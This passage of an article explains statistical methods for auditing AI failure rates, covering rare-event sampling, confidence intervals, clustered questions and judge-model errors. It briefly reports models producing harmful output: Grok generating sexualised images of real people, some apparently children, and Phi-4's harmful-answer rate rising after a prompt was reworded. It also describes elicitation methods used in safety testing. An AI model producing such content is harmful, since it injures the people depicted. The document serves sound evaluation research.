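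If the auditor spends half of 100,000 trials on refund questions, each refund failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures, and any other failure counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The auditor expects about 45 refund failures, which together count as 0.9. In 95% of audits there are no other failures, so the estimate is around 0.9 in 100,000, which is slightly too low. In the other 5%, a single failure on another topic roughly triples the estimate.

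### The five-nines study

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to school maths problems. They turned the names and numbers in nine word problems into variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem, they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 of a model's answers, and counted a wrong majority or a tie as a failure.

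The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the water part of the ratio was 1. Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons in these cases, although the conversion was unnecessary.

To find such inputs automatically, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

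1. Give every value of every variable the same probability, and test a batch of problems.
2. Calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q*.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards these frequencies, and test a new batch. Do this for ten rounds.
4. Mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original uniform distribution. With 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10.
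5. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted failures, with a 99% confidence interval.

The largest saving was for Gemini on one problem with 16-answer votes, where uniform sampling needed 156 times as many problems as the method to get an equally narrow interval. With four-answer votes on the same problem, there was almost no saving. Larger votes filter out random slips and leave the errors that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. Of the 52 combinations of model, problem and vote size reported with 10% mixing, more than half had a saving below a factor of 3, and only six had a saving above a factor of 10.

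Even these savings depend partly on hindsight. Kim and colleagues took the best results across many batch and sample sizes, counting only those whose intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repeated runs. They could check this because they had calculated the true rate from a billion simulated draws. An auditor wouldn't know the true rate, and so would have to choose the batch and sample sizes without this check.

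The study also did not demonstrate savings at five-nines reliability. On one problem, the three models failed between 254 and 614 times per million. Some combinations of model and problem produced no failures in a million trials, which gave an exact 99% interval from 0 to 5.3 per million. That is below the 10 per million that five nines allows, but it came from counting failures over the full million trials. The cross-entropy method can't improve on uniform sampling until it finds a failure. It also needs inputs that can be described by a few variables, and customers' questions are much harder to describe that way than maths templates.

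### Reweighting a model's answers

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Around 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000.

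An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another with the same meaning. After an AI model reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. The method also needs access to the tested model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

The more serious problem is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned to write more secure code. They reversed the effect of the fine-tuning until insecure code became common, then graded 1,024 answers. They used the probabilities of the insecure answers to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate was changing, and extrapolated in a straight line back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct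 counting.

Reweighting the same answers worked well when the failure could take only one form. On longer programs with several possible failures, one reweighted estimate was 77 times too low and another was 11 times too high. The largest error from extending the line was a factor of about eight. The worst reweighted estimates came when the altered model rarely wrote the insecure programs that the original wrote. An auditor could discover this only by the direct counting that the method is supposed to replace.

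Other methods leave the model unaltered. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of their sampling to partial answers that look likely to end in a failure. Another method searches for inputs that trigger the failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest behaviours this search often finds none, making the estimate zero.

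### Forecasting from near misses

A test set without failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ, as *a*ψ + *b*. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, even when *n* is much larger than the test set.

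To check these forecasts, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

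The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, which made the task easier. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors to chance variation in the highest scores, a tail that curves away from the straight line, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set.

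More careful curve-fitting can help with the second cause, but not the third. If one prompt in a hundred million reliably breaks a model, a random test set of a million will probably not contain it, while ten billion user queries will contain about a hundred. When a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a forecast from the common prompts alone can't reveal the problem. A worrying forecast is a good reason to test further, but a reassuring one isn't enough for an auditor to pass the system, because its error rate is unknown.

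## How wide should the margin of error be?

Most of the calculations so far treated each marked answer as an independent draw from the population. Tests of AI systems often break this assumption, and the auditor then reports a margin of error that is too narrow. The textbook standard error of a failure rate is

SE = √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of answers. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of *p̂* gives a 95% confidence interval. For 16 failures in 200, this runs from 4.2% to 11.8%, fairly close to the exact interval of 4.6% to 12.7%.

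Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI developers to report a standard error with every test score, which few of them did. But the textbook formula works only if the answers are independent and there are enough of them for the observed rate to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true rate.

### Small samples and scores near zero

Suppose the billing assistant answers 20 questions without a failure. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, but 20 answers can't prove that the assistant never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

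Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such failures matter more as tests become more specialised. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) Expert questions are expensive. CUAD, a test of contract reading, has only 510 labelled documents and cost an estimated $2 million to make.

An interval is calibrated if its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, matches the stated 95%. Nobody knows the true value in a real audit, so statisticians check coverage by simulation:

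1. Choose a true failure rate and a sample size.
2. Have a computer generate random passes and failures at that rate.
3. Calculate the interval from these results alone, as an auditor would.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the interval contains the true rate.

The count has a margin of error of its own, about 3 percentage points with 200 repetitions and 0.4 points with 10,000.

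Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This average is high partly because it includes many systems with middling accuracy, for which the formula works well. If the true failure rate is 1%, intervals from 100 questions contain the true accuracy only 63% of the time, because 37% of samples contain no failures and give an interval of zero width.

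For a case this simple, adding up binomial probabilities gives the coverage without simulation. The table compares four methods on 20 questions.

| Method | 95% interval after no failures in 20 | Coverage if the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 92% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 92% |
| Exact binomial | 0% to 16.8% | 98% |

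The Wilson interval contains every failure rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from *p* itself:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The Wilson, Bayesian and exact intervals all have a width above zero even when the auditor sees no failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. But a 95% exact interval always has at least a 95% chance of containing the true failure rate, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who has promised a maximum error rate.

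Their case for the Bayesian interval is also a little weaker than it looks, because the main simulations drew true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. This guarantees the right coverage on average. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones.

Another common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the auditor's own results and measures how much the score varies between them. It doesn't solve the problem, because if all 20 results are passes, every new sample is also 20 passes and the score doesn't vary. Bowyer and colleagues found its coverage too low in small tests, and in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against using it for samples under 100. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method for each kind of data based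 on simulations, and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Questions that come in groups

Larger samples improve the normal approximation, but they don't make the answers independent. Suppose an auditor tests a document assistant with 500 questions, 10 about each of 50 documents. If the assistant misreads a document, it will probably get several of that document's questions wrong.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which social scientists use for data of this kind:

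SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ_*c* Σ_*i* Σ_*j*≠*i* (*s*_*ic* − *s̄*)(*s*_*jc* − *s̄*))

Here *s*_*ic* is 1 if the assistant fails on question *i* about document *c* and 0 if it passes, and *s̄* is the overall failure rate. The sum covers every pair of questions about the same document. If failures tend to occur on the same documents, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within a document are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

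To plan a test, it is easier to use the correlation ρ between results on two questions about the same document. With *m* questions per document, the variance of the failure rate is larger than the textbook formula implies by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 questions are as informative as about 135 independent ones.

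Suppose the assistant fails on 40 of the 500, or 8%, and the tolerance is 5%. The textbook interval runs from 5.6% to 10.4%, so the assistant's failure rate seems to exceed the tolerance. The clustered standard error is √3.7, or 1.9, times as large, which widens the interval to between 3.4% and 12.6%. That interval includes 5%, so the auditor can no longer tell whether the claim is true. If the true failure rate were exactly at the tolerance, an auditor who ignored the clustering and used a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the claim about 20% of the time.

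| Documents | Questions per document | Total questions | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Writing ten times as many questions about the same 50 documents helps much less than doubling the number of documents. The effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many questions the auditor adds.

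Miller calculated clustered and textbook standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the textbook one 0.44. On MGSM, which asks the same maths problems in several languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two differed by only 10%. Because the effect of clustering varies so much, the auditor has to measure it. Miller concluded that the intervals in the technical report on Llama 3, Meta's family of models, were probably too narrow for reading tests, because they ignored clustering. For tests that give partial credit, the intervals tended to be too wide, because the report used a formula meant for pass-or-fail results.

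### Too few groups

The clustered formula estimates how much documents vary using only those in the sample, so it becomes unreliable when there are only a few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school maths problem by filling in a template. Scores on tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Textbook intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Bootstrapping whole templates, which allows for the clustering, raised coverage only to 85%.

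A second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When Qiu took 40 tasks from two projects, the corresponding bootstrap intervals had 53% coverage. When all 40 came from one project, coverage was zero, because one project contains no information about how projects differ.

Qiu proposes that an auditor estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results, then multiply the width of the textbook interval by the square root of the design effect. In the ten-template example, ρ was about 0.74 and the multiplier 2.8. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems and to about 95% on the programming tasks. Coverage was as low as 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The correlation also varied between AI systems, so an estimate from other systems may not fit the system under audit.

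### Asking the same question many times

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. ρ is 1 for assistant A, which always fails on the same questions, and 0 for assistant B, which is equally likely to fail on any question.

Miller's advice is to average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from these averages. With *K* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of the score is

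(Var[θ(*x*)] + E[θ(*x*)(1 − θ(*x*))]/*K*)/*n*

where θ(*x*) is again the chance of failing on question *x*. Repetition reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Some testers instead try to remove the inconsistency by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model that way. If the model normally gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, at temperature zero it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The inconsistency becomes a difference between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. NAAIMES's *Automated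 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that answers can still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.

Each repeated request must also produce a new response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes an experiment with AI models as markers in which 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response. Anand caught this from the response identifiers; otherwise, the markers would have seemed perfectly consistent.

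Repeating prompts is the right method when the auditor wants to know about those particular prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put about 90 safety prompts to several models, first three times each and then many more times. Models with similar scores on the short test could have quite different failure rates on the long one. Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial, and concedes that the resulting margins may be too narrow if many answers are affected at once, such as by a temporary fault at the provider. Even without such faults, the margins apply only to the prompts tested, not to safety prompts in general.

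### One system, two margins

That distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). The report uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across all similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but their margins of error differ because the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy.

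Suppose the billing assistant's failure rate is 8%, so the total variance of one answer is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Differences between questions account for 0.0536 of this and the assistant's inconsistency for 0.02. An auditor draws 200 questions at random from October's log.

| Answers per question | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for all of October's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 points | ±3.8 points |
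| 10 | ±0.6 points | ±3.3 points |
| 100 | ±0.2 points | ±3.2 points |

With ten answers to each of these 200 questions, the assistant's failure rate on them is clearly above 5%, since the interval runs from 7.4% to 8.6%. For all of October's questions, the interval runs from 4.7% to 11.3%, which includes the 5% tolerance. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of ±1.2 points, which is too wide for the 200 questions and too narrow for all of October's. The vendor's claim covers all of October's questions, so the auditor needs the margin of ±3.3 points.

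With only one answer per question, the auditor can calculate the ±3.8 from the textbook formula but not the ±2.0, because the data don't separate inconsistency in the system's answers to the same question from differences between questions. The textbook margin is too wide for the fixed set, so using it errs on the side of caution.

Keller and colleagues compared methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to NIST, all the methods gave similar accuracy scores on GPQA-Diamond, but their intervals differed in width. For benchmark accuracy, the textbook intervals were much wider than necessary. For generalised accuracy they were valid, but averaging several answers to each question gave narrower intervals, and a generalised linear mixed model gave the narrowest.

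A mixed model of this kind describes the chance π_*ij* that system *j* answers question *i* correctly. In a simple version,

log(π_*ij*/(1 − π_*ij*)) = *a*_*j* − *d*_*i*

where *a*_*j* is the system's ability and *d*_*i* is the question's difficulty. The left side converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution, so it can predict performance on questions nobody has asked yet by averaging over that distribution.

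The extra precision comes from these assumptions. For example, if difficulties fall into two separate clumps, the narrow interval may miss the true value too often. NIST claims the advantage only for models that fit the data well, and notes that evaluators can partly check the fit.

Mixed models also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the benchmarks. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, than on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, but their results differed more between questions. An auditor who could pay for more answers would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on "Penguins in a Table" and from repeated questions on "Formal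 Fallacies". The mixed models' estimates of question difficulty were only weakly related to the difficulty labels given by GPQA-Diamond's question writers, so an auditor who used those labels for stratified sampling would probably gain little.

The wider margin still depends on how the questions were sampled. The billing questions are a random draw from a real log, but Miller describes the population behind a typical benchmark as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used any random sampling of questions and 7.0% relied on it entirely. For the rest, the population of "similar questions" is hard to define, and the standard error doesn't account for bias in how the writers chose the questions.

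### Sharing information between groups

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) treat error bars like Miller's as a starting point. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where some tests have fewer than 20 data points because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They use Bayesian hierarchical models, a family that includes mixed models with priors on the unknown quantities. These models group answers by question, questions by topic and topics by wider domain, and estimate all these levels together.

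A hierarchical model estimates a small group's failure rate partly from the other groups' results. Suppose the billing assistant fails on 3 of 10 refund questions and on 8% of questions overall. If failure rates usually differ little between topics, the model might give the overall rate as much weight as 50 questions. The estimate for refunds is then (3 + 0.08 × 50)/(10 + 50), or 11.7%, instead of 30%. A full hierarchical model sets this weight partly from the data.

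Borrowing makes estimates more stable, but it can hide a topic on which the assistant does badly. If the assistant fails on 30% of refund questions, 11.7% is a serious underestimate. With 30 failures in 100 refund questions, the same weight would give an estimate of 22.7%. An auditor looking for weak spots should also report the raw counts. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that the method requires choosing priors and checking carefully that the software has found a stable answer.

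If a developer treats a score of 25% on a dangerous-capability test as a warning sign, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are almost equally worrying, and a score without a margin of error gives no principled way to handle such close calls. With a Bayesian model, the developer can estimate the probability that the true score is above the threshold, and decide in advance how high that probability must be to trigger action.

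### What the guidance asks for and what evaluators do

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments on a draft of another document, NIST AI 800-2. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks, and for analysing and reporting the results.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, supports the draft overall but objects to how it treats repeated runs. The draft presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times.

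The researchers mainly argue that a single run can't show whether failures always occur on the same tasks or are unpredictable. Developers can fix or avoid the first kind much more easily. The researchers also ask for the variation on each task and the severity of the worst failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

This is a strong case for repeating at least some questions, but the draft's view of repetition as a trade-off is reasonable for an auditor who only needs an overall failure rate. In the billing example, collecting ten answers per question costs ten times as much as collecting one, but only narrows the margin for October's questions from 3.8 to 3.3 points. Spending the same money on 2,000 different questions would narrow it to 1.2 points. The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026, recommends several runs per question,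 within the budget, along with a power analysis and some measure of uncertainty. It accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals, but doesn't explain when each is calibrated.

Many evaluators don't meet even this standard. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand found that between 46% and 67% of 628 papers that use AI models to mark answers reported some kind of uncertainty. The reviews covered different kinds of paper, and Anand's count could include textbook standard errors calculated on clustered data, so the higher figures don't show that practice has improved. Fewer than a quarter of the papers in Anand's review stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Without this, a reader can't tell whether 1,000 answers came from 1,000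 questions or from 100 questions asked ten times.

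## What if the marking of the outputs is itself unreliable?

The calculations so far assumed that every answer was marked correctly. Human markers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a judge model, an AI model that marks another system's outputs as acceptable or not. It can mark 10,000 answers overnight, but it gets some wrong, and its mistakes usually don't cancel out.

### How a judge's errors bias the failure rate

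Two numbers describe a judge model's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags. If the assistant's true failure rate is *p*, a share *p* of its outputs are failures and a share 1 − *p* are good, so

measured rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of correct answers (its false positive rate, or FPR). If the billing assistant's true failure rate is 5%, the judge will flag about 14% of its answers, made up of 4.5 percentage points from real failures and 9.5 from false alarms. Even an assistant that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 10%.

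A larger sample doesn't help with this. The margin of error is ±0.7 points with 10,000 judged answers and ±0.07 points with a million, but both margins are centred on 14%, not 5%.

A lenient judge causes the opposite problem. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01, an assistant with a true failure rate of 6% has a measured rate of about 4.5%, which is below the tolerance. The more answers this judge marks, the more confident the auditor becomes that the assistant complies.

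If the auditor knew both rates, the bias would be easy to remove:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

But the result is very sensitive to the FPR. A measured rate of 14% means a true rate of 5% if the FPR is 0.10, but only 2.6% if it is 0.12. The auditor has to estimate the FPR from a limited number of human-marked answers, and the estimate could easily be off by 0.02.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

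Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into the test. They presume non-compliance and write the tolerance as α. The test has five steps:

1. People mark a small random sample of the system's outputs, the calibration set.
2. The judge marks the same outputs. The auditor estimates the TPR from the *n*_*F* outputs that people marked as failures and the FPR from the *n*_*G* that they marked as good.
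3. The auditor converts the tolerance into the measured rate that a system exactly at the tolerance would have: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
4. The judge marks a much larger sample of *n*_*J* outputs, which gives the measured rate.
5. The system passes if the measured rate is below a critical value *c*.

At the 5% significance level, the critical value is

*c* = α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/*n*_*J* + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*_*F* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*_*G*)

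The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling variance of the judged outputs. The other two account for the uncertainty in the estimated TPR and FPR. A small calibration set makes these two terms large, which lowers the critical value and makes the test harder to pass.

Take a tolerance of 5%, a judge with an estimated TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.1, and 10,000 judged outputs. The calibration set has 20 known failures and 180 good outputs. The shifted tolerance α′ is 14%, and the three terms are:

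| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of judged outputs | 0.14 × 0.86/10,000 | 0.000012 | 3% |
| Estimate of the TPR | 0.05² × 0.9 × 0.1/20 | 0.000011 | 2% |
| Estimate of the FPR | 0.95² × 0.1 × 0.9/180 | 0.000451 | 95% |

The square root of the total is 2.2 points, so the critical value is 14 − 1.645 × 2.2, or about 10.4%. A measured rate of 10.4% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the tolerance. Even an assistant that never fails would pass only about 58% of the time, because the estimated FPR varies so much from one calibration set to another.

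The FPR term causes nearly all of the problem. Most outputs of a fairly reliable system are good, so a small error in the FPR estimate affects almost the whole sample. Judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would raise the critical value by less than 0.1 points. If the auditor knew the TPR and FPR exactly, the critical value would rise to 13.4%, which corresponds to a true rate of 4.3%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap".

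The example departs from their design in one respect. A random sample of 200 outputs from an assistant that fails 2% of the time would contain about 4 failures, not 20. An auditor who wants 20 would have to take some from elsewhere, such as an older version of the assistant, and assume that the judge makes mistakes on those at the same rates.

### When are human labels alone better?

In this example, the auditor would do better without the judge. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 43% chance of passing with the judge, compared with 95% if people mark 200 randomly chosen answers instead. To give an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% an 80% chance of passing, the judge-based test would need about 1,150 good outputs in the calibration set, while a test using only human marking would need fewer than 300 answers.

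Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their test has more power than the human labels alone if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > (α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*p* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *p*))/(*p*(1 − *p*))

With a tolerance of 5%, a true failure rate of 2% and a TPR of 0.9, the FPR has to be below about 0.5%. The requirement is much looser when failures are common. With a tolerance of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, the judge with an FPR of 10% is good enough.

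The paper's experiments fit this pattern. The simulations used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. The researchers then tested two small language models at classifying toxic comments and hate speech, and a third, Alpaca-7B, at giving safe replies. Versions of Meta's Llama acted as judges. The new test wrongly passed bad systems no more often than intended. It had considerably more power than a test using only human labels when the judge was good, but often less when the judge was poor.

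The choice of prompt also mattered. Combining several prompts gave the judge a higher TPR and a lower FPR than using either of two single prompts. But an auditor who tries many prompts and keeps the best one needs fresh labels to measure its error rates, because the labels used to choose it will make it look better than it is.

The paper describes its cap on the Type I error rate as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem only caps the rate at 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. That term can matter. Suppose a judge never flags a good output but misses one failure in ten. If each calibration set contains 20 known failures, the judge will catch all of them in 12% of sets, and the auditor will then estimate a TPR of 1 with no uncertainty. Across all calibration sets, an assistant with a failure rate exactly at the 5% tolerance would pass more than 11% of audits with 10,000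 judged outputs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson limits for such cases.

### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the human labels differently. It doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the same outputs and corrects for the difference:

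estimated rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

Suppose people find 4 failures in 200 random answers (2%), while the judge flags 24 of the same answers (12%). The correction is −10 percentage points, so if the judge flags 11.6% of the large sample, the estimated failure rate is 1.6%.

This removes the bias, but the correction is itself noisy. With the same judge and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the 200 human labels alone. Later versions of the method therefore give the judge a weight λ:

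estimated rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In this example the best weight is about 0.15, which makes the 200 human labels as informative as roughly 230. If the judge's FPR were 1% instead of 10%, they would be as informative as roughly 460. With a well-chosen weight, a poor judge therefore does little harm but also helps little.

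In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than the new test, though less than a test that knew the judge's true error rates. They present the new test's lower power as a trade-off, because the test shows how the judge goes wrong, which helps the auditor choose a better judge. Prediction-powered inference doesn't show this because it treats the judge as a black box.

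The trade-off seems avoidable in many audits, because an auditor can calculate the TPR and FPR from the same human labels and still use prediction-powered inference for the verdict. The main exception is a calibration set that isn't a random sample, like the one with 20 known failures. Prediction-powered inference would then give the wrong correction, because the average gap between human and judge labels depends on how many outputs are failures. The "Noisy but Valid" test only needs the judge's two error rates to stay the same.

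A third option is to let the judge decline to give a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad give the judge an uncertainty threshold, chosen so that a Clopper-Pearson limit on the share of wrong verdicts stays below a stated cap. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if that doesn't help enough, it abstains and flags the answer for human review. With a cap of 20%, one judge accepted about 45% of the answers to a set of trivia questions without searching.

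This is a sensible way to decide which answers people should mark, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The answers the judge accepts are probably easier than the rest, and a 20% share of wrong verdicts is far too high for checking a 5% tolerance. Badshah and colleagues also left the flagged answers out of their evaluation instead of having people review them.

### When human markers disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. But human markers also have a TPR and an FPR, and the same formula applies to them. If people wrongly fail 2% of good answers and miss 10% of bad ones, they will measure a failure rate of 2.9% for an assistant whose true rate is 1%. A judge model calibrated against these labels will reproduce the human errors, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the markers will look more accurate than it is.

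Suppose two people mark the same 200 billing answers. They agree that 6 are failures and disagree about another 8. If an answer counts as a failure only when both markers fail it, the failure rate is 3%. If one marker is enough, it is 7%. The tolerance is 5%, so whether the observed rate exceeds it depends on the rule.

The auditor should choose this rule before marking starts, and later check why the markers disagreed. If one of them misread the price list, a third person can settle the matter. If the criterion is vague ("the answer should be helpful"), there may be no correct answer for a third person to find, and the auditor should sharpen the criterion or report the result under both rules. Feng and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest that models may need to treat the true label as not directly observed. They also warn that any bias in the human labels carries over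 to the certificate.

### The Grok image estimate

A well-known estimate from January 2026 depended heavily on marking. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted image with one click using Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users asked it to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January.

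The non-profit's researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million. They classified 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised and appearing to show children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 images on X, which gives estimated totals of about 3 million and 23,000.

The sampling uncertainty is easy to calculate:

| Category | Count in sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% interval from sampling alone |
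|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3.00 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Apparently of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,300 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* repeated another version of the second figure, one such image every 41 seconds. In those terms, the same interval runs from about 34 to 50 seconds.

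These intervals assume perfect marking. An AI tool marked the images, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95% for identifying sexualised images. This score combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct flags/(2 × correct flags + false flags + misses)

An F1 score alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false flags and how many were misses. If the score holds for this sample, the true total is about 2.7 million if all the errors were false flags and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. The marking adds an uncertainty of roughly 300,000 images in either direction, ten times the margin from sampling. Even the lower total supports the conclusion that Grok produced millions of sexualised images, by the researchers' definition.

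The figure for children is much more sensitive to marking errors. If the AI tool had wrongly flagged 1 in 200 of the other images as a sexualised image of a child, it would have produced about 100 false positives, as many as the whole reported count. The same error rate among the non-sexualised images would have added only about 35 to the 12,995.

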